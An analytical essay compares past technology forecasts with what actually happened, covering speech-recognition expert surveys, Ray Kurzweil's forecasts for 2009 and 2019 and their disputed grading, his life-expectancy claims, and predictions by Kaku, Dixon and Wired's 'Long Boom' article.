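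Hidden Markov models, which represent speech as a chain of states that produce sounds, were still the standard method in 2003, when 41% of respondents thought most recognizers would never stop using them. In 2009, the earliest date anyone gave for that change was 2013. Neural networks began to take over part of the models' work in 2012. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) attributes recent progress largely to end-to-end models, in which one network learns to turn sound into text. The median forecast from 2015, which was 2025, therefore looks reasonable, but respondents had already seen neural networks succeed by the time they made it.

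The 2009 group saw more of the change coming than this suggests. Its median date for the end of hidden Markov models was seven years earlier than the 2003 group's, and the median for abandoning n-grams, which predict each word from the few words before it, moved from 2100 to 2045. Meanwhile, the median for human-level accuracy moved five years later. Many researchers apparently sensed that their methods were reaching their limits, but they don't seem to have concluded that better methods would bring the other milestones sooner.

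The 2100 median for dictation reflects a split among the researchers of 2003 rather than agreement that it was a century away. About half gave a date, which averaged 2033, and 47% answered "never". The median evidently treats "never" as later than any date, so the middle answer was one of the last few dates that anyone gave. Six years later the share answering "never" had grown to 56%, which made the median "never".

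### Why parity was still ahead in 2021

In January 2016, Microsoft's chief speech scientist, Xuedong Huang, said that speech recognition would reach parity with people within three years. Moore records the remark in *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*, an online timeline, along with Huang's caveat that "understanding is a different story". Microsoft claimed parity that October. The researchers Moore surveyed in 2015 had expected parity in 2030, and the group surveyed in 2021 gave the same date. Also in 2021, Hannun wrote that machines had passed professional transcribers on two of the most studied benchmarks.

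The two views are compatible because Moore's statement doesn't specify a test. Huang's company could choose one, and it chose English telephone calls. Some respondents had made this distinction in 2015, noting that companies were already claiming human-level results on particular tasks. Researchers also disagreed about the human error rate. Microsoft's group called it a moving target in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), and *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (2021) still contrasted Microsoft's claim with IBM's finding that people did better.

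People who rely on transcripts had good reason to doubt that parity had arrived. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (Kuhn, Kersken and colleagues, 2024) describes a mismatch between the industry's claims and the serious problems that deaf and hard-of-hearing users report. The researchers tested common services and found that accuracy varied widely between vendors and between recordings, so a good average is little help to someone who has to follow a particular lecture.

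Still, 2030 was also the median answer in 2003 and 2015, and in 2021 it was a round number nine years away. The 21 people who answered that year may have meant little more than "in about ten years".

### Whether people would use it

The statement about accuracy concerns what a machine can do, while the one about dictation concerns what people do. In 2021 the medians for the two were 20 years apart. Researchers saw this difference from the start. At the 1997 workshop, many firmly believed that most PCs would come with dictation but wondered how many people would choose to use it.

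Some forecasts of use moved later even while recognition improved. In the 2009 and 2015 surveys, the median forecast for when people would do most of their searching on mobile phones by speech was 2025. In 2021 it was 2042. The median for booking flights by talking to a machine over the telephone moved from 2007 in the first survey to 2032 in the fourth, when 41% answered "never". They pointed out that booking on the web was easier. A recognizer has to be better than the alternatives as well as understand what people say, and charts of word error rates don't show how it compares with them.

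For a third paper, *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, Moore, Li and Liao (2016) asked the general public a modified version of the questions and ran a second survey about awareness and use. Ordinary people were more optimistic than the experts about what the technology might offer. Yet most users preferred typing to talking, and they gave accuracy, privacy and the need to be online as the main obstacles. *Vocal Interactivity in Crowds, Flocks and Swarms* (Moore, 2019) reports that only 26% of respondents used a voice assistant regularly. *Is Spoken Language All-or-Nothing?* (Moore, 2016) cites a survey in which 13% used one every day and 46% had given up after one try.

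Complaints about accuracy were reasonable for assistants but already outdated for plain dictation. When Stanford researchers compared dictating with typing in 2016, the speech software's error rate was 20.4% lower than that of people typing in English and 63.4% lower in Mandarin, according to the news site Flatland. James Landay, one of the researchers, thought that people had asked Siri a question, got a wrong answer and never considered dictating their messages. Embarrassment also discouraged people from talking to their phones. In a survey of 500 people that Fortune (2016) reported, 70% used Siri at least sometimes, but only 3% of iPhone owners admitted to using it in public.

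Moore offers a further explanation, the habitability gap. A speech system becomes easier to use as it accepts a wider range of requests, until people can no longer tell which requests will work and usability drops sharply. On this account, a partial improvement can make a system harder to use, so a forecaster can't assume that people will use a system more as it improves. The explanation applies better to assistants than to dictation, where users can say anything and immediately see what the system transcribed.

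The setting also affects how much people use voice assistants. A 2019 student study at Moore's university found that over half of smart-speaker owners used their voice assistant several times a day, while half of smartphone owners hardly used theirs. Speaker owners had bought a device that they operate by talking, but they also use it at home, away from strangers, and mostly for music, searches and alarms, which require little conversation.

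### Kurzweil's dates and the experts'

Moore took the dictation statement, and five others that he added in 2003, from books by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. The experts therefore dated the same events as a well-known optimist:

| Event | Kurzweil | Experts in 2003 | Experts in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People create most text by dictation | 2009 | 2100 | 2050 |
| Answering machines ask callers what they want and how urgent it is | 2000s | 2015 | 2030 |
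| Most routine business takes place with a virtual personality | 2009 | 2043 | 2070 |
| Telephones translate between callers | 2000s | 2030 | 2034 |
| People mostly use computers by gesture and conversation | 2019 | 2053 | 2050 |
| Pocket-sized listening machines for people with hearing loss are common | 2019 | 2020 | 2026 |

The 2003 medians are all later than Kurzweil's dates, by one year for the listening machines and by about 90 years for dictation. By 2021 all his dates had passed, and the median respondent still put all six events in the future. This justified the experts' caution, but their own dates were not necessarily good, since their 2015 date for the answering machine had also passed.

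The experts also had to interpret vague statements for themselves. Microsoft launched Skype Translator in 2014, and anyone could download a preview the following year. Kurzweil's statement requires only that translating telephones "allow two people across the globe to speak to each other" without a shared language, which the program arguably did. Nobody in 2015 answered "never" to that statement, but the median answer was still 20 years away, so most respondents must have wanted something better or more widely used. A generous reader could judge the same forecast to be only a few years late.

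## Kurzweil's 1999 forecasts for 2009 and 2019

Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes daily life in detail for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Kurzweil had invented a machine that reads print aloud to blind people and had built commercial speech recognizers, so he had first-hand knowledge of some of these technologies. He also had a general theory of why technology speeds up. Two of his four dates have now passed. Kurzweil rated 86% of his forecasts for 2009 as right or nearly right, while two groups of volunteers who graded the same chapter arrived at 42% and 30%.

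### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, accepts that every technology levels off. Progress in shrinking the transistors on a chip, for example, follows an S-curve and will reach a limit. He claims a new method then takes over, so the overall trend continues. By his count, computing has used five methods since the US census of 1890: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to come next.

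Stine had seen the same succession in vehicles, and it stopped soon after he projected it forward. Kurzweil argues that computing should be different because engineers use the latest computers to design the next ones, and people spend more on computers as they improve. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) adds that storing or sending a bit of information takes almost no material or energy, so the physical limits are far away. Computing does differ from aircraft in these ways. Kurzweil therefore had a model of what produces the trend, which naive extrapolation often lacks, but he gave his dates without error ranges.

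The 2001 essay puts the argument into equations. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W and that knowledge grows at a speed proportional to V. Together these give

dW/dt = a · W

where a is a constant. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially. He then lets spending on computers grow exponentially as well, at a rate n:

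dW/dt = a · e^(nt) · W

Now the growth rate itself rises exponentially, which he calls double exponential growth. His data appear to show it. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. (The solution he prints is slightly wrong. It simplifies to a constant raised to the power t², which accelerates more slowly.)

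The result holds only if *a* stays constant, meaning that a given amount of computing power yields as much new knowledge late in a technology's history as it did early on. If discoveries get harder as they accumulate, growth may not be exponential. For example, if knowledge grows in proportion to the square root of W instead of W itself, the first equation makes W grow with the square of time. Kurzweil and his critics disagree about whether discoveries get harder, and the model assumes they don't.

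Kurzweil applied the same idea to technical progress in general, whose pace he thought was doubling every decade. From this he calculated that 25 years would bring a century of progress at the 2001 rate. The total is exactly 100 years if each decade is counted at the pace it reaches at its end (ten years at double speed, ten at four times and five at eight times make 20 + 40 + 40 = 100). If the pace rises smoothly, the total is about 67 years. He also believed that the acceleration was itself accelerating, which could close the gap, but there is no unit of general progress with which to check this.

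Kurzweil also applied the law to the economy, writing that its underlying growth rate would double about every decade. Doubling from 3.5% a year, the pace he said policymakers considered safe, implies 7% by 2011 and 14% by 2021. The US economy has not sustained growth close to either rate.

In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that his law of accelerating returns covered all of technology, but by 2010 he was restricting it to information technologies. He complained that people tried to refute him by asking why razors didn't have eight blades yet, and answered, "Shavers are not (yet) an information technology." The narrower law is more plausible but harder to test, because he can say that any field that fails to accelerate hasn't become an information technology yet.

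### What he forecast for 2009

Some of the forecasts were clearly right. Kurzweil wrote of 2009, "Individuals primarily use portable computers", and laptops outsold desktops worldwide for the first time in the third quarter of 2008, by 38.6 million to 38.5 million. He also correctly predicted that portable computers would become much lighter and thinner.

Other forecasts were plainly wrong, including several listed in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, a 2010 IEEE Spectrum article by the science journalist John Rennie. Kurzweil predicted that cars would drive themselves on intelligent highways. He also expected students to work on computers weighing less than a pound, mostly by voice and stylus, while software did the teaching and teachers looked after motivation and well-being. He forecast that the US economy and stock market would grow continuously through 2019, which the financial crisis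 had disproved by 2008.

Most of the disagreement concerns a third group of forecasts, those about technology that existed in 2009 but that few people used. Kurzweil had predicted that people would commonly use translating telephones. He conceded that none were on sale as of June 2009, but counted the forecast as fulfilled because translation apps for smartphones appeared in the following months. *'Human' machines*, a 1999 review in The Christian Science Monitor, had told readers to expect something more ambitious, a translating telephone perfected within ten years that would let a Japanese friend hear your English as Japanese, in your own voice.

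### How different people graded him

Kurzweil graded his chapter on 2009 twice in 2010 and counted a different number of forecasts each time. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the chapter into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering website Youtopia, graded them separately. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. Thirty-four people made a total of 3,078 judgements, and 24 of them graded every statement.

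| Grader | Year forecast | Statements | True or nearly | False or nearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 assessors | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

The remaining statements were rated partly correct in Kurzweil's gradings and impossible to decide in the others. His October total consists of 115 "entirely correct" forecasts and 12 "essentially correct" ones that he expected to come true within a year or two. For 2019, the assessors rated half of the statements plainly false. They all agreed on only five statements, all of which they rated false. The forecasts about virtual reality did particularly badly.

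Luu, who took his list of forecasts from Wikipedia, scored Kurzweil at 7%.

These percentages depend heavily on how the grader divides the text. For example, Kurzweil forecast that in 2009 intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of the volunteers marked the first statement false and the second true, for a score of 50%. A grader who treated the two as one forecast would give it 0%. Kurzweil's own score dropped from 94% to 86% when he divided the chapter more finely. The forecast about local roads was also an easy one, but Armstrong's scale, like Kurzweil's, gave easy forecasts as much weight as hard ones.

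The grader's strictness affects the score just as much. Before recruiting any volunteers, Armstrong picked ten passages at random and found five of them more or less true. Another reader gave the same passages 10% to 20% because he required every part of a passage to be right, while Armstrong gave partial credit when most of it was. Armstrong calculated that even with his more generous grades, and no prior opinion about Kurzweil's accuracy, the odds were about 99 to 1 that fewer than 86% of the forecasts were true. That calculation treats the forecasts as independent, but they aren't. When speech recognition stalled, the forecasts about dictation, translation and talking to computers all failed together.

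None of this shows that Kurzweil did worse than other people would have. Armstrong considered even 30% accuracy much better than chance, because a specific forecast can be wrong in many more ways than it can be right. He called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing himself. It's hard to compare Kurzweil with other forecasters more exactly without a list of similar forecasts they made in 1999.

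### How many computers does a person carry?

Kurzweil wrote of 2009, "People typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies", and added that a local network would connect them. He graded this prediction essentially correct, but IEEE Spectrum considered it obviously doubtful.

They disagreed very little about what people owned. Kurzweil described someone at a desk with a phone, a digital camera, a music player or a wireless headset in their pockets, and a computer and a printer in front of them. That makes about half a dozen devices. He got to a dozen by pointing out that many devices contain more than one computer, and by counting each core in new two-, four- or eight-core processors as a separate computer. One reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil* objected that a processor with several cores isn't more than one computer, and wasn't in 1990 either.

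Kurzweil's forecast that people would have a dozen computers around their bodies is false if "computer" means a device that a person would call a computer, doubtful if it means anything with a chip in it, and nearly true if it means a processor core. "Around their bodies" could also mean only devices people wear or carry, or include those on their desks. Even using the most generous count, Kurzweil wrote only that people would pass a dozen "very soon", although he also thought one could already call having a dozen typical. The wireless links he mentioned mostly joined devices in pairs, such as a phone and its headset.

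Kurzweil was similarly lenient in judging his prediction that computers would be "embedded in clothing and jewelry". His evidence includes music players that people clip to their sleeves and a range of jackets with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets.

One way to test such a reading is to ask whether it makes the forecast already true when Kurzweil made it. Rennie applies this test to a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said, "By 2010 computers will disappear." If this meant only that phones and other small devices would do some of a computer's work, it predicted little that was new, because many people in the audience probably had such a device in their pockets.

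Some of Kurzweil's other defences are stronger. He was right to object that his critics had quoted a few failures and left out the successes. Critics also sometimes graded him as if he had predicted that everyone would have a display that projects images directly onto the eye. He had predicted only that such displays would exist, and some did.

### The life-expectancy forecast

At the end of the 2001 essay, Kurzweil calls human life span "another one of those exponential trends". He writes that people gained a few days of life expectancy every year in the eighteenth century and a couple of weeks every year in the nineteenth. By 2001, he writes, they were gaining "almost a half a year every year", and he expected genomics and related fields to raise the gain to "more than a year every year within ten years". From then on, average remaining life expectancy would rise each year instead of falling.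 Writers on aging call this longevity escape velocity.

For 2001, Luu gives a gain in life expectancy of 0.2 years per year in the United States, 0.3 worldwide, and 0.1 among groups that already lived long. Kurzweil's figure of half a year per year is well above all three. The worldwide figure is also the wrong one to use, because much of that gain came from poorer countries catching up.

The forecast also assumes acceleration. For the annual gain in life expectancy to rise from half a year to a full year in a decade, it has to double in that time, which is the pace Kurzweil assumed for technology in general. But his own history of life expectancy shows much slower acceleration. If people gained two weeks a year around 1850 and half a year annually in 2001, the gain doubled about every 40 years. The table shows when the gain would reach one year per year from each starting point.

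| Gain per year in 2001 | Doubling every 10 years | Doubling every 40 years | No acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Kurzweil) | 2011 | 2041 | never |
| 0.3 (world) | 2018 | 2070 | never |
| 0.2 (United States) | 2024 | 2094 | never |
| 0.1 (long-lived groups) | 2034 | 2134 | never |

Rounding 0.3 up to 0.5 made the predicted date about seven years earlier. The assumed doubling mattered far more, because without it there would be no date. Kurzweil named a mechanism, the revolution in biology, but didn't estimate how many years of life any part of it would add. Luu also points out that life expectancy since 1950 has followed a roughly straight line that bends slightly downward, and that Kurzweil, who usually plots his trends, didn't plot this one.

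In 2010 Kurzweil described the same history differently. He wrote that medical progress had been linear so far and would become exponential now that biology had become an information technology. He put life expectancy at 37 years two centuries earlier and close to 80 in 2010, which is an average gain of about 0.2 years per year. Luu's figure for the United States in 2001 is the same.

In countries where people already live long, the pace in recent decades was about the same. The Ukrainian news report *Futurologist says life expectancy will soon grow faster than we age* (24tv.ua) summarizes a study by the epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues, which found that life expectancy in eight of the longest-lived countries and Hong Kong rose by an average of 6.5 years between 1990 and 2019, or 0.22 years per year. The gains were shrinking in most of these places, and each further year required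 a larger cut in death rates than the one before.

The National Center for Health Statistics (2026) reports that American life expectancy rose by 0.6 years in 2024, to 79.0, more than Kurzweil's half a year. According to Tsai (2026), in *Provisional Data*, the death rate fell by 4.6% in 2025, to a record low. But CBS News' *Life expectancy in U.S. hit record high of 79 years in 2024* attributes the 2024 rise partly to the end of the pandemic, along with fewer deaths from heart disease, cancer and drug overdoses. A country recovering from a sudden loss can gain quickly for a few years. If Americans had gained a year every year since 2011, their life expectancy would now be over 90.

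The forecast also mixes two metrics, life expectancy at birth and the years a person has left. Kurzweil later explained that he meant the second. Life expectancy at birth rises when fewer children die, which produced much of the twentieth century's gain but doesn't help anyone who is already 60. In the US table that 24tv.ua quotes, a man of 60 can expect 21.79 more years and a man of 61 can expect 21.04. To prevent that drop of three quarters of a year, medicine would have to add slightly less than Kurzweil's full year, but at an age where progress is harder.

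Kurzweil still makes the forecast. Luu found that in 2016 he gave the date as 2029, and in mid-2026 Ynetnews' *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* reported a date of around 2032. The predicted date has moved 21 years later in 25 years. He now expects artificial intelligence to speed up the search for drugs, and in The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* he says that computers will be testing treatments on "simulated humans" by 2030. Even if that works, researchers would need decades of observation to show that a treatment adds 20 years to people's lives. According to 24tv.ua, he says that research already gives people back about four months for each year they live, whereas in 2001 he put the gain at almost six months.

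### Was he right but early?

Kurzweil's main defence is that his critics disagree with him by far more than a few years. He has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Kurzweil writes that if a computer passes in 2033, he will lose the bet but his view of the future will still be "essentially correct", because Kapor had implied that it would take centuries, if it ever happened.

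If one person predicts that something will happen in 2029 and another says it never will, the first forecast is much better if it happens in 2033. But Kurzweil was forecasting exponential trends, where a small error in the date is a large error in the quantity. He had forecast a supercomputer capable of 20 million billion calculations a second by 2009. A critic called this "wildly, laughably wrong", and late in 2010 the fastest machine ran at about one-eighth of that speed. Kurzweil replied that IBM would switch on a computer that fast in 2012. If speed doubles every year, an eightfold shortfall is equivalent to a three-year delay.

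Kurzweil says he took up forecasting because inventors usually fail through bad timing. IEEE Spectrum judges him by that standard, noting that a company that had prepared for self-driving cars or widespread speech translation by 2009 could have been in trouble. Forecasts that came true late are also limited evidence for his method. Most of his forecasts describe things that stay true once they have happened, such as the spread of a device, so almost any list of such forecasts scores better as the years pass, whatever method produced it.

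Some readers have proposed more definite versions. Perhaps everything arrives ten years late, so that his 2009 is our 2019 and his 2019 will be our 2029. Or perhaps everything takes twice as long as he thought, in which case the 2019 forecasts are due in 2039. Both versions imply that the 2009 forecasts should have come true by 2019. In 2026 they should look good, and the 2019 forecasts should look mixed. A rough check:

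| Forecast | Due | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computers have all-electronic memory and almost no moving parts | 2009 | True of phones; most new laptops have no disk, though many still have a fan |
| People commonly use speech translation on the telephone | 2009 | Apps work well enough for ordinary conversation, about a decade late |
| Unmanned aircraft dominate warfare | 2009 | A stretch in 2009, much less so since the war in Ukraine |
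| Cars drive themselves on intelligent roads | 2009 | Some cars do, on ordinary roads |
| Software teaches and teachers mainly motivate | 2009 | No |
| The US economy grows continuously through 2019 | 2009 and after | False for good since the 2008 recession |
| Neural networks are in wide use | 2019 | True, and already true in 2019 |
| Carbon nanotubes are a common material for computer circuits | 2019 | No, chips are still silicon |

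"Right but early" describes the first three rows of the table, but not the forecasts about roads or unbroken growth. Engineers put the intelligence into the car instead of the road, so there is now little reason to build the highways Kurzweil described. People had been able to meet online for years but had mostly preferred not to, and it was a pandemic that made two of his 2019 forecasts come true for a while in 2020, when most teaching and most meetings took place at a distance.

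### Which kinds of forecast did best

In 2020 a reader in the discussion of *Assessing Kurzweil* argued that Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change, but did much better on software. The nanotube circuits he forecast were still nowhere near ready, while live captions, translation apps and the wide use of neural networks had all arrived, mostly within the previous few years. The reader doubted that anyone in 1999 could have predicted these by extrapolating from the past progress of speech and translation systems.

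Readers who checked the 2009 forecasts around the end of 2008 had often reached the opposite conclusion. They found his hardware extrapolations fairly good and his software forecasts far too optimistic, mainly because speech recognition then seemed to have stopped improving. The software forecasts went from his worst to among his best once neural networks became the dominant approach, so their assessment depended mostly on the year it was made.

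Kurzweil's forecasts have remained weakest in biology. Besides the life-expectancy forecast, he had high hopes for drugs that cut off a tumor's blood supply. In the book he predicts only that they will help reduce cancer, but an imaginary interviewer from the future tells him that they have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer. He replies that he hadn't been willing to predict that. Cancer was still among the top three causes of death in the United States in 2024.

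Another division, between what machines can do and what people do with them, holds up better over time. One reader of the 2009 list gave Kurzweil 6 out of 7 on purely technical forecasts but 5 out of 24 on social and economic ones. For many of the failures, the technology existed but people hadn't adopted it. The speech researchers in Moore's surveys made the same distinction and were much more doubtful about use than about accuracy.

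One of Kurzweil's best forecasts concerned only what computers would be able to do. In 2001 he wrote that by the second decade of the century they would read on their own and understand the text, and that people could then have them read all of the world's literature. How much language models understand is still disputed, but by 2020 companies were training them on enormous collections of text, and the chatbots that followed could answer questions about most of it. His date was close, although little about the speech and translation systems of 2001 suggested that computers would progress so far by then.

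## Other popular forecasts of the 1990s

Like Kurzweil, other popular writers of the late 1990s extended the decade's trends into the new century. In 1997 the physicist Michio Kaku published *Visions*, and Wired magazine ran "The Long Boom", a cover story describing the world up to 2020. In 1998 Patrick Dixon, who gave talks to executives about the future, published *Futurewise*. They got several trends roughly right but still made wrong predictions, usually because they assumed that a cheaper component would lead to a particular product, or that a new technology would take over as soon as an old one reached its limits.

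### Kaku's one-cent chip

Kaku thought earlier forecasts had failed because each reflected one person's narrow viewpoint, and he called Kurzweil's forecasts "preposterous". He considered his own safer because he had interviewed more than 150 scientists over ten years and was reporting their emerging consensus. Penguin Random House advertised his book on the same grounds.

Kaku still extrapolated from past trends when forecasting computers. According to a review in Physics World, he assumed that computing power would double about every two years and that forecasts based on this would be reasonably accurate beyond 2020. Luu reports that Kaku expected a microprocessor to cost 10 cents in 2000, one cent in 2010 and a tenth of a cent in 2020, making it as cheap as scrap paper. Kaku concluded that homes, cars, clothes, jewelry and even money would become "smart".

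A tenfold fall per decade means that the price halves about every three years, which is modest next to the commonly quoted 18-month doubling, but the price of a chip was the wrong metric to extrapolate. When the cost of a component halves, a manufacturer can sell the same chip for half the price or a chip with twice as many components for the same price. Makers of the main processors in computers mostly added components, because buyers wanted faster machines. Very simple chips do sell for a few cents today, but as Luu points out, Kaku's forecasts of smart objects also ignored the cost of everything around the processor. In *A Scientist Predicts the Future* (Kaku, 2014), he again expected chips to cost about a penny, this time "in a decade or so".

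Kaku also expected raw materials to become 60% cheaper between 1997 and 2020, with knowledge replacing resources as the source of wealth. Luu found that an index of commodity prices had risen. The forecast was wrong even after adjusting for inflation. US consumer prices rose by about 60% over those years, so a 60% drop in real prices would still have required the index to fall by about a third.

Unlike most of the others, Kaku foresaw that progress in chips would run into trouble. He expected silicon to keep improving at its old pace until 2020, when "quantum effects will necessarily dominate and the fabled Age of Silicon will end". Optical, molecular, DNA or quantum computers would then take over. Progress in computers actually slowed long before 2020 but continued afterwards, and nearly all computers still use silicon microprocessors. Luu takes Kaku to mean that the microprocessor itself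 would be obsolete by 2020, but a review from the Center for Applied Policy Research dates its disappearance to 2050. If the review is right, that part of the forecast isn't due yet.

Luu traces the forecast to one idea that Kaku applied to many fields: that technologies based on quantum physics will prevail. Kaku expected fiber optics to last because they use lasers, which he called "the perfect quantum device". This is an odd way to distinguish fiber optics from microprocessors, since transistors also depend on quantum physics.

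The interviews did little to prevent these errors. Times Higher Education's *Forecaster fails to detect any clouds* objects that compiling an expert consensus was not a new idea, and places Kaku among the writers most tempted into incautious forecasts. The result also depends on which experts are interviewed. One reader, quoted in Foresight Institute's *physicist michio kaku dismissive of nanotech*, suspected that Kaku had already made up his mind about nanotechnology and interviewed only people who agreed with him, though this is only a layman's impression. Even a fair sample of experts can be collectively wrong, as the speech researchers in Moore's surveys were. And a scientist who knows how small a transistor can get has no special knowledge of what a chip will sell for, or of how many people want a refrigerator they can talk to.

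### Dixon's phone lines and paper-thin screens

Dixon expected most households in rich countries to have several phone numbers by 2005, and most executives to have far more lines at home than they then had at work. He had noticed that phone lines were getting cheaper, and Luu grants that he was roughly right about how far prices would fall. But households didn't add the extra lines, because even a cheap line is worth having only if there is a use for it. In the late 1990s, people often ordered a second line so that a modem or fax machine wouldn't block the first. Broadband soon carried calls and data over one connection, and mobile phones gave each member of the household their own number.

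Dixon could have predicted this, because in the same chapter he forecast that people would use mobile phones in most of the places where they then used landlines, which Luu marks as "totally on the nose". But he didn't consider how that would affect demand for landlines. A lenient grader could count mobile numbers as lines and mark both forecasts correct, although the context shows that Dixon meant lines into the home.

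Dixon also reasoned from price when he forecast flat-rate calls to anywhere in the world. He thought calls would become so cheap that recording their length and distance would cost more than the calls themselves. Flat-rate calling did arrive, but for other reasons. The record of a call takes up far less data than the call, and Dixon expected storage to become much cheaper. Luu's phone company still logs his calls even though it doesn't charge for them individually.

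Screens were getting thinner in 1998, and Dixon extrapolated this trend to predict "paper-thin display sheets by 2005". Much of the thinning came from replacing bulky picture tubes with flat panels, a change that manufacturers could make only once. A flat panel still needed glass, a light source and electronics, so a sheet that behaved like paper would have been a different product rather than a thinner flat panel. Folding phones, on sale since 2019, have screens that bend, but those screens sit in a case with a battery. Dixon also expected electronic books with more than a hundred paper-thin pages, but one screen turned out to be enough because it can show every page in turn.

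Some of his errors were pessimistic. He predicted that digital cameras would take until 2020 to match the image quality of film, but they did so much sooner.

### Wired's path to 2020

The cover of Wired's July 1997 issue promised 25 years of prosperity, freedom and a better environment, according to *The end of the Long Boom* (Dunn, 2022). Peter Schwartz, a futurist, and Peter Leyden, the magazine's features editor, wrote the article, which was reposted on the mailing list Nettime. They wrote that the world economy had grown by an average of 3% a year from the 1970s to the early 1990s, and by more than 4% in 1996. They forecast that growth would reach 6% by 2005, enough to double the world economy in 12 years.

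They were therefore extrapolating the rise in the growth rate as well as the rate itself. A year or two of growth above the long-run average is weak evidence that the rate will keep rising, and by their own figures even the postwar boom had averaged only 4.9%. In a later book, they and a third author called growth of 4% to 6% sustainable, and Knowledge at Wharton's *mapping out the next 20 year boom* called their vision "both compelling and achievable". World growth was strong in the mid-2000s, but it never settled at 6%, and the world economy shrank in 2009 and 2020.

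Schwartz and Leyden did have a model of what would produce the growth. Free trade would spread, and five waves of technology would raise productivity: personal computers, telecommunications, biotechnology, nanotechnology and alternative energy. They cited research suggesting that a new technology takes about a generation to pay off, which would explain why computers had done so little for productivity up to then. They attached dates to many of the steps:

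| Forecast in "The Long Boom" | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Online sales reach $10 billion | 2000 | Too low; US online retail alone was more than twice that |
| Teledesic's global internet network is operational | 2002 | The company never built it |
| Intel builds a chip with a billion transistors | About 2010 | Intel passed a billion in 2006 |
| The oil market collapses as carmakers turn to hydrogen | 2008 | Prices did collapse late that year, because of the recession |
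| Engineers reliably build objects atom by atom | 2015 | No |
| Almost all new cars are hybrids, mostly using hydrogen | 2020 | Most new cars still ran on gasoline or diesel |
| Four astronauts land on Mars | 2020 | No |

The chip forecast extended a trend that was still going, and if anything it was too cautious. Several of the failed forecasts depended on technology that nobody had yet made work. Schwartz and Leyden expected silicon chips to run into technical barriers around 2010, and quantum computing to be ready in time to replace them. Kaku also assumed that successors to silicon would arrive in time, as Stine had assumed about the next kind of vehicle.

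In their forecast for cars, they dismissed battery cars for running out of charge after 60 miles. They forecast decades of improvement in chips, medicine and fuel cells, but no improvement in batteries after 1997. By 2020, new battery cars commonly went more than 200 miles on a charge and outsold hydrogen cars by more than a hundred to one.

Some of the numbers can't have been checked carefully. Schwartz and Leyden describe 11 billion people watching the Mars landing. To reach that figure from about 5.9 billion in 1997, the world's population would have had to grow by 2.7% a year, faster than it ever has. Yet a few sentences later they write that the population has largely stabilized.

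### The list of things that could go wrong

Schwartz and Leyden wrote that their article was "not a prediction, but a scenario", and a sidebar listed ten "scenario spoilers" that could cut the boom short, including a Russia that "devolves into a kleptocracy", a halt to European integration, a cultural backlash against progress and "an uncontrollable plague". The list looked prescient when it later spread online, and Snopes' *Did Wired Mag Publish ‘Scary Accurate’ Predictions About 21st Century in 1997?* confirmed it was genuine.

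Schwartz and Leyden's list of ten spoilers was very good, but it had no effect on their forecast because they gave no probabilities. If each spoiler had a 10% chance of happening, independently of the others, the chance of avoiding all ten would be 0.9^10, or about 35%. At 20% each, it would be about 11%. Real troubles tend to occur together, which would raise both figures somewhat. Even so, anyone who took the list seriously had reason to doubt that the boom would run its full course.

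A futures consultant writing for The Good Men Project objects that the article amounted to a forecast because it gave only one scenario. He says scenarios are supposed to come in sets of three or four, to show a range of possible futures. By his count, about half of the spoilers have happened, perhaps more.

Karpf, in *The Curse of the Long Boom*, quotes a later essay in which Leyden says that all ten spoilers appeared in some form but "still did not stop the overarching story". Leyden's evidence is the spread of the internet, the rise of China and an increase in the Dow Jones share index from 5,000 to 30,000. The article deserves credit for China, but share prices and internet users are different metrics from the growth rate that Leyden and Schwartz had projected. And if all ten of the things that were supposed to endanger the boom can happen without counting against the forecast, it's hard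 to see what would. Karpf argues that people who refit their predictions in this way never learn anything from them. Schwartz also still believed in the long boom, according to Open Culture's *How to Predict What the World Will Look Like in 2122* (2022).

### Grading the futurists

Luu wanted to find out which forecasting methods work. To avoid choosing the forecasters himself, he began with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and looked for those with predictions old enough to check. Most had been too vague or had looked too far ahead, so he properly scored only three. He later added others from memory.

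| Forecaster | What Luu used | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | 59 forecasts from a list on Wikipedia | 7% (4 right) |
| Michio Kaku | About the first half of *Visions* | 3% |
| Patrick Dixon | 79 forecasts from the introduction and first chapter of *Futurewise* | 10% (8 right) |
| Steve Yegge, software engineer | 9 predictions from 2004 | 50% (4.5 right) |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | 23 bets | 100%, by Caplan's own count |

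He graded each forecast as written, so if an author predicted two things together, both had to happen. This is one reason he is harsher on Kurzweil than other graders are. He left out statements that something "may" happen, because they can't turn out false. In *Visions*, this excluded statements about cures for large classes of cancer and a series of remarks about self-driving cars. The rule is reasonable, but it means that only an author's more confident statements count.

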